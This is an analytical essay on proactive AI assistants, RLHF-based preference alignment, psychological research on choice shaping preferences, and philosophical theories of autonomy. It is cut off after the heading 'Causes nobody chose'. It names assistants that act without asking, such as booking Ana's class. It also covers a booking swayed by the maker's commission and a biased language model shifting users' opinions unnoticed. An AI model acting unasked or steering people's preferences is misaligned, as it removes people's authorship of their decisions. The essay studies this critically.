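# Autonomy and alignment when AI assistants shape what people prefer

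## Assistants that act first, and the preferences they are meant to serve

An AI assistant is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that does things for a person, such as answering questions, drafting messages, searching, booking and buying. Most assistants wait for a request, but a growing number also take anticipatory action, which means they predict what the person will want and act, or prepare an action, without being asked. These predictions are about the person's preferences. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, whether or not the person has put it into words.

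Often the person has such a ranking, and the assistant predicts it, well or badly. But sometimes the person has no ranking yet, and what the assistant does first affects the one they form. This matters to philosophers of autonomy, who ask what makes a decision a person's own, and to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people want.

### What assistants now do unasked

The mildest products make suggestions and leave the decision to the user. Now Nudge, a feature of Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones, bases its suggestions on what is on the screen. In one example from Samsung's *Everyday Moments, Made Easier with Galaxy AI* (2026), two friends text about a night out, and the phone recognises the date, shows what is already in the calendar for that day and offers to add the event.

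Personal Intelligence, which Google launched in January 2026, connects the Gemini assistant to a user's email, photos, and YouTube and search history. It is off by default and mostly answers requests, but its answers can go beyond what the user asked. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes a customer in line at a tyre shop who asks for the tyre size of the family minivan. Gemini also suggests a set for all-weather driving, which the customer had not asked for, because it found road trips to Oklahoma in the photo library.

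Meta's Muse, released in September 2026, goes further. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it makes suggestions unprompted and acts on details a person mentioned only once. It can turn a recipe video someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list, propose a menu for their dinner party and take account of the guests' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. OpenAI's rival family of agents, dots, works similarly. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that detects a $300 price drop on a television the user bought a few weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

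Requiring the user's approval is typical. Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or buys something, and Google designed its background agent, Gemini Spark, to do the same, according to Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026). An assistant that spent its owner's money without asking would go beyond how these companies describe their products, but not very far. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users of dots define what the agents may do on their own, and *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026), an investor's column on the new assistants, reports that many early adopters already let their agents complete some tasks automatically.

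*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity as anticipatory behaviour by which an agent tries to address a user's needs, opportunities or problems "without an explicit request". This research definition fits all of these products. The paper distinguishes three depths of intervention. An agent that *prepares* gathers or organises material and shows the user nothing, one that *suggests* presents its work for review, and one that *executes* acts without further confirmation. The right depth depends on the person and the task. For example, a developer might let an agent edit test code freely but insist on reviewing every change to the application itself.

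People seem to care about how deeply an agent intervenes, separately from the results. Oh and colleagues put scenarios to 30 participants and found that trust fell sharply after a single intervention at the wrong depth, even when the agent had done the task correctly. Returning to the right depth did not always restore trust. The sample is small, but the finding counts against the view that users will accept any amount of initiative so long as the outcome is good.

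### From judgements to a reward function

Most work on such assistants assumes some form of preference-satisfaction alignment, which means designing an AI system to do what best satisfies the preferences of the people it serves. This approach is appealing because the developer does not have to decide what is good for anyone. For example, the system books a window seat for a traveller who prefers the window and an aisle seat for one who prefers the aisle.

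To train a system to serve a person's preferences, developers must first express those preferences as numbers. They usually do this with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. For a traveller who prefers window seats, the rule might give a window seat 2 points and an aisle seat 1. Training then adjusts the system so that it more often takes actions that score well. A programmer could write the seat rule by hand, but nobody can do that for "offer help when it is welcome and otherwise keep quiet", so developers estimate that rule from people's judgements.

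The best-known way to do so is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers have a model produce two responses to the same situation and ask a person which is better, and they repeat this many thousands of times. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score that accounts for the choices people made. A common formula ties the two together. If *r(x, a)* is the score of response *a* in situation *x*, the probability that a person picks *a* over *b* is

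$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. A lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of three points about 95. Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make people's actual choices as likely as possible. Finally, they train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

People can judge an assistant's anticipatory actions with a simple yes or no. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, Proactive Agent, whose developers recorded whether people accepted or rejected its offers of help. The developers trained a reward model on those decisions and used it to tune whether the assistant should offer help. Similarly, users of Google's Daily Brief, a morning digest, can steer it with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

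Xuan and colleagues object that the standard procedure pools feedback from many people and so fits the assistant to an average that may suit no individual user. They first trained an assistant on the simulated daily routines of 1,000 invented personas to teach it how people express wishes about things like timing, tone and how much control to keep. The assistant then adapted to each real user using small amounts of feedback. Participants in a 34-person study more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses and reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted over several sessions.

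### What the method assumes

RLHF and related methods treat a person's judgement roughly as a measurement of their preferences, one that may be noisy but does not change them. This assumes that the preferences exist before anyone asks about them, stay fixed between the judgement and the action it guides, and are independent of the system that serves them.

All three parts of the assumption appear in the formula. The score *r(x, a)* is supposed to have a value before the person chooses, so that the choice reveals it. The score does not depend on time, so judgements made in March still guide actions in October. It also has no term for how the assistant has affected the person in the meantime. A developer could include the whole history between the person and the assistant in the situation *x*, and the model would then score actions as a person with that history would judge them, but the calculation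 still would not show whether the history had changed how the person judges.

Developers of these products recognize that people change. Xuan and colleagues fault existing datasets for treating preferences as static. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), which explains how Google's feature works and where it fails, admits that the model can miss a divorce and suggest an anniversary dinner with the former partner. The model can also treat heavy metal tickets bought for a brother as evidence of the user's own taste, or recommend a steakhouse a week after the user mentioned not usually eating steak. Google also gives the example of a parent who only goes to a golf course for a son, but whose hundreds of photos there may lead Gemini to infer that the parent loves golf.

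In each of these cases, the system gets a fact about the user wrong. Telling it "I don't like golf" should correct the error, and better data or quicker updating should make such errors rarer. This applies even to a preference that shifts after a divorce, since the assistant didn't cause the divorce.

If the assistant itself caused a preference, quicker updating would only make the record match the user perfectly, without showing where the preference came from. Satisfaction that rises over several sessions could mean either that the assistant came to fit its users or that the users came to fit the assistant. The first explanation is plausible for the participants in the study by Xuan and colleagues, because people probably do arrive with views about when they want to be interrupted. It is less safe for matters on which people have no view yet, and psychologists have evidence that choosing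 can itself create preferences.

### Ana's pottery class

Ana has moved to a new city. Her assistant enrols her in an evening pottery class without asking her. She goes and enjoys it. Whether the assistant did well seems to depend on which of three things was true of Ana beforehand.

In version A, she already wanted to take up pottery but had not said so, and the assistant correctly inferred this, perhaps from videos she had saved. The thermometer picture holds because the assistant detected a preference it had no part in making. One can still object that it should have asked before booking, and the participants who lost trust in an agent for acting at the wrong depth might well agree.

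In version B, Ana had not thought about her evenings. Her preference was unformed, meaning that she had no settled ranking for the assistant to discover. Left to herself, though, she would have looked around, thought it over and settled on pottery. The assistant could therefore be right or wrong about what she would have chosen, since that did not depend on what the assistant did. It reached her conclusion before she did, so if she lost anything, it was the process of looking around and thinking it over.

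In version C, Ana again had no view, but this time she would have come to love whichever class she tried first, pottery or the choir. Suppose that after a term of pottery she would rate pottery 9 out of 10 and the choir 5, and that after a term in the choir she would give the opposite ratings. If the reward function scores the assistant by her later verdict on the class it chose, enrolling her in either class earns a 9. Something else then has to break the tie, such as which class had a free place or which one paid the assistant's maker a commission.

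This makes C the hard version. The prediction "Ana will love pottery" comes true because the assistant acted on it, and "Ana will love the choir" would have come true in the same way. Her feedback would favour either choice, so it cannot expose a mistake. Her case also differs from ordinary indifference, because someone who does not mind whether they get tea or coffee still does not mind after drinking one, whereas Ana finishes the term with a definite preference and probably a new set of friends.

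She may have wanted a pleasant evening in company all along, which either class would provide. For small choices, that may be enough. But this preference doesn't settle which class the assistant should book, and the class determines whom she meets and what she becomes good at. If the choice were of a career or a religious congregation, a general wish for something fulfilling seems a weak basis for someone else to choose for her.

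Asking first would not remove the difficulty either. Suppose the assistant only mentions a pottery class on Tuesdays and Ana agrees to the booking. Her agreement surely bears on whether the decision was hers. But in version C she still comes to love pottery because she tries it first, so a suggestion can shape her preferences as much as an enrolment can. A poster in the lift of her building could have the same effect, and few people would say the poster had taken over her life. Unlike the poster, though, the assistant's suggestion was chosen for her by a system that reads her email and was trained to earn her approval.

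This raises the question of whether handing a choice to such an assistant respects a person's authorship of their decisions or removes it. A person authors a decision when their relation to it makes it count as their own, and theories of autonomy differ on what that relation is. A second question is whether alignment methods that aim to satisfy preferences still work when the assistant influences those preferences. Formal work on this second question replaces the fixed preferences behind *r* with ones that change in response to the assistant's actions.

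The answers can differ. In version B the assistant has a clear goal and achieves it, but Ana takes no part in the decision. She takes part in version C if she accepts the suggestion, but the assistant could not have worked out from any fact about what she wanted that it should suggest pottery.

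## Preferences that exist beforehand and preferences made in choosing

The three versions of Ana's story differ in whether she had a preference before the assistant acted and, if she had none, in how she would have formed one. In version A she had an unspoken preference, meaning one she already had but had not told the assistant. In versions B and C her preference was unformed, meaning she did not have one yet. A constructed preference is a ranking that a person forms by choosing, being asked or trying something.

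An assistant can simply discover a person's preference only if it is already formed but unspoken. Discovering a fact means learning something that would be true whether or not anyone learned it. If Ana already ranks pottery above the choir, an assistant that guesses "choir" is wrong even if it never acts on the guess, and anyone could expose the mistake by asking her. If she has not yet formed a preference, there is no ranking for the guess to match. The assistant can still forecast the ranking she would form, as in version B, but that forecast has a correct answer only if she would form the same ranking whatever prompted her to form it.

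### Reading preferences off past choices

People have preferences that they struggle to put into words, and AI systems can infer some of them from behaviour. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) gave 267 American adults 13 choices between two lotteries, such as a certain sum against an 80 per cent chance of a larger one. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries on their behalf. The researchers set up two agents per person, both running on Claude Opus 4.5. One was given only the person's 13 choices and the other only the instructions. Both predicted what the person would pick in 13 new pairs. Participants could earn real money from the agents' picks, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

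The agent that saw past choices predicted 74 per cent of the new ones correctly, compared with 71 per cent for the agent that saw instructions and 65 per cent for an agent that had no information about the person. With as few as two past choices from the less obvious pairs, an agent could predict as well as it could with the written instructions.

The gap between the two agents is small, and it arose because the participants had trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, an agent following them reached 73 per cent, so words could convey nearly all the information. One would expect this difficulty with preferences that are unspoken because they are hard to state.

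Participants also had to decide which of the two agents should act for them. Excluding people for whom the agents tied, 56 per cent delegated to the better one, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. Most people's choices matched their expectations, with 82 per cent picking an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but those expectations were often wrong. Those who trusted their own written instructions expected the agent using them to do better, but on average it did worse.

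An agent may also receive written instructions that conflict with what people did. In such cases, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time. Which evidence an assistant follows therefore depends partly on the model.

The 74 per cent is a fair test of discovery because the agents did not affect the choices they were predicting. Participants made the new choices themselves, without knowing that anyone would compare them with a prediction. The agents still failed to predict about a quarter of the choices, and better AI might not have helped much, since a standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same data, scored 75 per cent. Some of these errors are surely due to noise, but older experiments with gambles suggest that others could involve choices where people have no single ranking to discover.

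### Two ways of asking, two rankings

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1 dollar. The long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67 per cent chance of losing 2 dollars. The two bets pay almost the same on average. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

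If students had used the same ranking to choose between the bets and to price them, they would have put the higher price on the bet they chose. But every time they chose the safe bet, 127 of the 173 students asked more for the long shot they had turned down. Carelessness alone would have produced reversals in both directions, but the opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that the two questions make people focus on different things. Someone naming a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards for the risk, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets can compare the odds directly. One student said he valued the long shot differently when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

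The effect persisted when students played for money. In a later round, 14 students made each choice three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel. Eleven still reversed at least some of the time. One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, had chosen the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but had priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Anyone who stands by such answers can lose points indefinitely, because the experimenter can sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, buy that back for 400, and repeat the cycle, gaining 150 points each time. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven students and explained this trap to those whom gentler persuasion had not swayed. Nine eventually changed some of their answers, and two refused, insisting that their original answers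 reflected how they felt.

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas, so unfamiliarity with gambling does not explain it. Reversals were less common when students named the most they would pay for a bet than when they named the least they would sell it for, but 46 of 66 still reversed more often in the predicted direction than in the other.

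The students felt definite preferences between the bets, even though the bets had equal average value. On a four-point scale of how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, the average was close to 3, and it was just as high when they later priced the other bet higher. This counts against the idea that they were indifferent and answered more or less at random. A person can therefore feel a definite preference that would have been the opposite if the question had been different. Two assistants could both read their evidence correctly and still disagree about what people prefer. One that learned from the prices people set would rank the long shot first, and one that learned from their picks would rank the safe bet first.

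### Whether choosing changes what people like

Reversals show that a question can shape the answer, but the effect may not last. Other researchers have studied whether choosing has a lasting effect on preferences. This work began in 1956, when Brehm, in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, asked 225 students to rate eight household articles, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on an eight-point scale. Each student then chose one of two articles as payment and rated all eight again.

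After choosing, students tended to rate the chosen article higher and the rejected one lower. The gap between the two ratings widened by 0.8 to 0.9 of a point when they had started close together, and by 0.1 to 0.6 when they had started further apart. Thirty other students received an article as a gift, without choosing, and their ratings of it did not rise once Brehm had corrected for the normal drift of ratings. Brehm attributed the change to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding views that clash with what one has done. Someone who has just given up a good radio can ease that discomfort by deciding that the radio was not so good.

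Half a century later, Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that this design would show the gap widening even if nobody changed their mind. Ratings measure liking imperfectly, and a choice gives more evidence of it. Suppose someone ranks one print seventh and another ninth, then picks the ninth. Her first ranking was probably slightly wrong. She is unlikely to repeat the error when she ranks the prints again, so the print she picked will tend to move up even if choosing it didn't change how much she likes it.

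A few lines of algebra make this precise. Let *d* be how much more a person really likes the first of two items than the second, and suppose it never changes. The first rating shows a gap *g*, which is *d* plus some error. The second shows *d* plus a fresh error that averages zero. Let *s* be +1 if the person chooses the first item and −1 if they choose the second. Researchers measure how far the ratings move towards the chosen item, which is *s* times the change in the gap. Now take everyone whose first rating showed the same *g*, and suppose that their true gaps average out to *g*. The expected movement is

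$$E[s(d - g)] = \mathrm{Cov}(s, d)$$

The right-hand side is the covariance between choice and true liking, which is positive whenever people tend to choose what they like more. Researchers would then find an apparent change of preference in people whose preferences are fixed.

Brehm left out 48 students who chose the article they had rated lower. He found that their ratings, if anything, had also moved towards the chosen article, and concluded that the omission was harmless. But Chen and Risen's argument predicts the same movement in people whose preferences never changed, so his finding is consistent with both explanations.

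The algebra depends on the assumption about averages. If first ratings tend to exaggerate differences, a second term can offset some or all of the false effect. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, by Alós-Ferrer and Shi, showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated, although a more limited version holds.

Chen and Risen's experiment does not depend on the theorem. They had 80 people rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose after the first ranking but before the second, and for them the two prints moved apart by 2.20 places on average. The other half chose only after both rankings, and the prints had already moved apart by 1.75 places. A choice cannot cause a change that came before it, so most of the classic effect in this experiment was an artefact. It is harder to say whether all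 of it was, because a modest real effect could easily go undetected with groups of 40.

Later researchers designed experiments in which people's choices could not reveal their existing preferences. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) describes one by Sharot and colleagues. People rated holiday destinations, then saw nonsense symbols and were told that these were two destinations shown too briefly to see. After choosing one and learning which destination they had picked, they still rated it higher than before, and some of the changes were detectable up to three years later. Critics object that picking blindly hardly counts as choosing.

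*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies, with 2,191 participants, whose designs were free of the artefact. Choosing shifted preferences by 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and the paper found no sign of publication bias. Choosing therefore seems to change what people like, by an amount that psychologists usually call small to moderate.

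### Defending a choice one did not make

Preferences shift more when people are mistaken about what they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time and, on the most generous count, 26 per cent in all. When they missed a swap, they explained the choice they had not made in as much detail and with as much confidence as their real ones. Some cited features that only the swapped-in face had. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

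Their 2013 follow-up tested whether the mistake affected later choices. Forty participants made a first round of choices, with some swaps, and then chose again from the same pairs without swaps. They picked the face they had first chosen 93.3 per cent of the time if the photographs had not been swapped, but only 56.6 per cent of the time if they had. For undetected swaps the figure was 43.8 per cent, meaning that participants now mostly preferred the face they had originally rejected. This last figure may be misleading, because people with weak preferences may be the most likely to miss a swap, which would create a selection effect much like the one Chen and Risen described. The comparison across all swaps does not have this problem.

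In a second experiment, participants who held the rejected photograph for ten seconds, knowing that they had rejected it, stuck to their first choice 78 per cent of the time, against about 62 per cent for participants who had received a swap. Looking at the rejected face for longer therefore does not alone explain the change in preference. Johansson and colleagues conclude that believing one has chosen something drives the change more than choosing it does. On this account, people learn what they like partly by observing what they appear to have picked.

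A recent challenge is that many participants notice the swaps but keep quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two computer-based versions of the task. In the first, 41 people chose between colour photographs and objected to 56 per cent of the swaps as they happened. Afterwards, they correctly picked out 83 per cent of the swaps they had let pass. By the paper's count, up to 33 of the 41 had noticed swaps without mentioning them. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others assumed the swaps were part of the experiment. Their pupils also widened at swaps they did not report, which suggests surprise.

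This weakens the claim that people cannot tell what they chose. It weakens it less for faces, which the original studies used, because participants in the second experiment later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not reported. It also does not explain why people would then pick the swapped-in face in a new round, unless they were still playing along or had changed their minds. But it does show that silence is poor evidence of agreement. An assistant that treats an uncorrected action as approved would make the same mistake as an experimenter who counts every unreported swap as unnoticed.

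### Where preferences hold

This doesn't mean that people invent their preferences afresh each time. Chen and Risen's participants who ranked the 15 prints twice before the critical choice gave very similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean identical. When Brehm's students rated articles that they had neither chosen between nor read about, the correlation between their first and second ratings was 0.95.

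Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI researchers should treat preferences as things people construct in interaction, but even they describe abstract values, such as security and benevolence, as relatively persistent. They also read the research as showing that choices change preferences most often when those preferences are initially weak or uncertain. Brehm's results fit this reading, since ratings moved most when the two articles had similar ratings at the start. The studies of swapped choices fit it too, since people in both 2025 experiments objected more often when they had been confident in their pick. The same paper cites a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85 per cent of the swaps, and another in which people answering questions about their own rule-breaking caught almost all of them.

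Ellis and Huang found a similar gradient with lotteries. The agent that saw past choices predicted 99 per cent of the easy pairs correctly but only 69 per cent of the hard ones. The 99 per cent is unsurprising, because in the easy pairs one lottery was so clearly better that nearly anybody would take it. The differences between people are more informative. Ellis and Huang counted how often each person made choices that violate the standard economic theory of risk, up to a maximum of four. Each violation lowered the accuracy of the agent with written instructions by 4.1 percentage points, and that of the agent with past choices by 2.6. They suggest that people with more violations have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. These people's preferences might also be less settled, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

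The rule that construction is strongest where preferences are weak is true by definition, and predicts nothing, if "weak" just means "easily changed". Brehm avoided this problem by measuring the ratings before the choice. People's own reports of how strongly they feel are less reliable, since Lichtenstein and Slovic's students reversed choices that they had marked as firm. Repeating a choice does not prove that the preference came before it either. Choices in the face experiment were 93.3 per cent consistent, but deceiving people about their first choice cut this to 56.6 per cent, so some of the consistency must have come from what they believed they had already picked.

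### What Ana would have chosen

The evidence that people construct preferences as they choose is strongest for choices like Ana's evening class. She has never had to choose between pottery and choirs, so the assistant has no past choices to learn from. If she had always loved working with clay, the assistant might be able to learn that, as Ellis and Huang's agents did with attitudes to risk.

The assistant could be told to book whatever Ana would have chosen without it. This works in version B, but in version C the result depends on whether, say, a neighbour mentions the choir before she happens to walk past the pottery studio. There may be a fact about which would have happened first, and so about what she would have chosen, even if nobody can know it. But "without the assistant" covers several situations. She might have searched online, asked a colleague or stayed at home, and each could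 have led to a different choice. Even if we pick one of these situations, the result still depends on a neighbour's small talk, which seems a poor reason to prefer one class to the other on Ana's behalf.

Asking her directly may not produce a single answer either. If asked which class she would rather take, she might think about which evening is easier to keep free. If then asked what she would pay for each, she might think about what she would bring home at the end, and name a higher price for the class she had just turned down.

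Version C describes a bigger change in preferences than the experiments found. The experiments moved ratings by fractions of a point or changed people's minds about strangers' faces, usually within one session, whereas Ana's opinions of two hobbies swap completely. But a term of weekly practice among new friends is also a much bigger intervention than a glance at a photograph.

The experiments also complicate the idea that the assistant should simply ask first. Brehm's students did not come to like an article more when they received it as a gift, and Johansson and colleagues found that people's belief that they had chosen had the largest effect on their later preferences. If the same holds for evening classes, Ana will grow fonder of pottery if she agrees to a suggestion than if the assistant enrolls her without asking. Asking matters a good deal because it lets her refuse, but it also makes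 her later enthusiasm weaker evidence that she already wanted to take pottery.

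## What makes a preference or a decision a person's own

Even if Ana did not want to take up pottery before the assistant enrolled her, her love of it after a term may be her own. People pick up most of their tastes without planning to, and few would disown a love of football because an uncle dragged them to their first match. Theories of personal autonomy are meant to explain when a preference with that kind of history is a person's own.

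Such theories usually set two kinds of conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003). Competence conditions require capacities such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity conditions require that the desires and values a person acts on are in some sense her own. Ana is a competent adult in all three versions of her story, so her case depends on authenticity. A person can also lack autonomy in only one part of life. An addicted smoker may govern most of his life well but have no control over his smoking. Similarly, Ana's choices about one evening a week could fail to be her own even though she clearly runs her own life overall.

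Whether a preference is a person's own and whether a decision is her own are separate questions. If someone has wanted to leave her job for years and her employer then dismisses her, she gets the outcome she preferred, but the employer made the decision. Someone who tosses a coin between two restaurants decides where to eat without preferring either. Ana's enrolment in version A resembles the dismissal, because she gets something she really wanted through a decision she did not make.

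### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, built the best-known theory on the fact that people have preferences about which preferences to have, which he calls second-order desires. A smoker who craves a cigarette and wishes he didn't has a first-order desire to smoke and a second-order desire to be rid of that desire.

Frankfurt's condition for authorship is roughly that a person acts on a desire and wants that desire to move her. He calls wanting a particular desire to move you to act a second-order volition, which is stronger than just wanting to have the desire. To illustrate the difference, he imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them better, but has no wish to take the drug. The doctor wants to have the craving but doesn't want to act on it, and so has no second-order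 volition to take the drug.

He illustrates this with three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The first hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. When he gives in, he can truthfully say that a force other than his own moved him, even though the craving is literally his. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which of his desires he acts on. The third is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. Frankfurt holds that this willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, although he would take it even if he did not want the craving to move him.

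Critics asked why a second-order desire should represent the person, since it is just another desire. If a craving counts as the addict's own only once she endorses it, her endorsement seems to need endorsing too, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that a decisive commitment ends the series. If someone wants without reservation to be moved by her wish to concentrate on her work, she can dismiss the question of whether she wants to want that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he later appealed to satisfaction with one's motives, meaning an absence of "restlessness or resistance" in response to them.

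It is unclear whether a decisive commitment to a desire is enough to make it the person's own. "Decisive" might mean that there are objectively good reasons for the desire, regardless of what the person thinks. Christman (1991) objects in *Autonomy and Personal History* that this would separate autonomy from the judgements real people make, although autonomy is supposed to mean governing oneself. "Decisive" might instead mean that the person has stopped questioning the desire, but people do that for many reasons, including tiredness.

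"Endorsement" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean acknowledgement or approval. Acknowledgement is too weak a test, because someone can acknowledge a trait as part of herself while wishing it away, as many addicts do. Approval is too strong, because people disapprove of plenty of traits that are fully theirs, such as procrastination. Gerald Dworkin had once held that autonomous people identify with their desires, but in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) he described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them. On this account, Ana can disapprove of some of her preferences and still be autonomous, as long as she is able to reflect on them and try to change them.

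Both versions apply only if the person already has a preference. Frankfurt points out that a person can only want a desire to move her to act if she already has that desire. In versions B and C, Ana has no desire for pottery when the assistant enrols her, so she has nothing to endorse or reject. In a footnote, Frankfurt allows one possible exception for someone who admires another person so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves that person, without knowing what it is. Ana could similarly want to want whatever her assistant picks. She would then have a second-order preference but still no ranking of the two classes.

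### Manipulated endorsement

A person's endorsement can also result from manipulation. Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* adapts a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann, a philosopher, works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought over for years. Their dean hires brainwashers who secretly erase Beth's competing values and install Ann's. Beth then stays late at the office to review a manuscript, which she would not have done before.

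Any test based only on Beth's present state of mind must have the same result for her as for Ann. Frankfurt accepted this. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes him as writing that, for moral responsibility, if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt added that the desire must fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's psychology, but this rules out only clumsy manipulation. Christman had already observed, about theories that require a well-integrated mind, that a thorough brainwasher could produce such a mind, and that the victim might go on developing her life in the direction the brainwasher had set.

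Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, defends Frankfurt's conclusion with a different argument. He considers another of Mele's cases, in which manipulators turn a woman into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then injures someone out of malice, it is reasonable to blame her, because blame is a response to the ill will a person shows others, and her ill will is real wherever it came from.

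Talbert may well be right about blame, but Scanlon distinguishes whether a person is responsible for an attitude from what makes it truly her own. The second question matters more for AI assistants. The worry about Ana's liking for pottery is that the assistant might have caused it, not that she is to blame for it. Frankfurt, who is willing to disregard how a preference arose, does little to answer that worry.

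Endorsement can be unreliable without anything as far-fetched as brainwashing. In the choice-blindness experiments, some people defended photographs they had rejected, and they would presumably have passed a simple test of endorsement.

### How the preference arose

If a person's present attitudes can be manufactured, one remedy is to look at where they came from. Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, gives the example of a woman who grows up in a culture that teaches wives to be subservient. She moves to a society full of opportunities and stays with her abusive husband, who tells her she can leave at any time. Nothing stands in her way except her own desires. Christman holds that she can still be unfree, because her upbringing gave her no chance to reflect on her values in the light of reasonable alternatives. On his theory, a person is autonomous with respect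 to a desire if she meets four conditions:

1. She was in a position to reflect on the process by which the desire developed.
2. She did not resist that process when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended.
3. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, unless she autonomously chose to expose herself to it.
4. Her judgements in this reflection, and the desires that result, are minimally rational, which mainly means free of obvious inconsistency.

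Resisting a process, in this sense, means being moved to counteract it. The person judges the process, not its result. A woman may not have wanted to fall in love with a particular man, but her love can still be autonomous if she does not object to how she came to feel it. Things that inhibit reflection include drugs and emotional stress. The third condition only requires that such things be absent. The person does not have to choose their absence at a higher level, so the theory avoids the endless series of endorsements.

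Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, observed that an earlier statement of Christman's theory applied its rationality test only to reflection on how a desire developed. Christman told Mele that he wanted present rationality to count as well. Otherwise, someone could form a desire sensibly and then hold on to it when doing so was no longer rational. Christman later also recast the test around non-alienation, as Quante (2012) discusses in *Autonomous by default*. The revised test is whether a person would feel estranged from a trait if she considered how she came to have it.

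A more serious difficulty is that historical theories need to separate good influences from bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that this is hard to do without relying on the idea of autonomy that the theory should explain. Christman leaves this judgment to the person concerned. He argues that for any process critics might condemn, one can imagine somebody who autonomously wants her choices formed that way, and that she should not lose her claim to self-government for using unusual means. This works for the second condition, but the third still relies on a list of things that inhibit reflection, and the person cannot settle that list herself while one of them is affecting her.

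The first condition is the most demanding one for AI. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) argues that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if the person could become aware of it, since otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits who she is. The paper cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote posts about social media with help from a language model that the researchers had biased for or against it. The writers' own opinions afterwards tended to move towards the model's. Only 10 per cent detected the bias when it agreed with what they already thought, and 30 per cent when it did not. It is debatable whether the rest were "in a position to reflect", because someone could have told them about the bias in one sentence but nobody did.

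Mele's own condition is narrower than Christman's. In his 2025 paper, he holds that a person is not morally responsible for an action if (1) for years, the person's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing; (2) the person was responsible for having those values; (3) manipulators then suddenly and radically transformed those values without the person's consent; and (4) the transformation left the person either unable to act otherwise or able to do so only because of other values the manipulators had installed.

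This condition rules out a certain kind of history but doesn't require a person to have any history at all. To explain why, Mele imagines Athena, a woman who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs and values and the ability to shed any of them. Nobody took earlier values from her, and Mele argues that, if such a being is possible, she could hold her values autonomously. In versions B and C, Ana is a little like Athena when it comes to her evenings. She has no earlier view for the assistant to overwrite, so a rule against overwriting doesn't protect her.

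### Causes nobody chose

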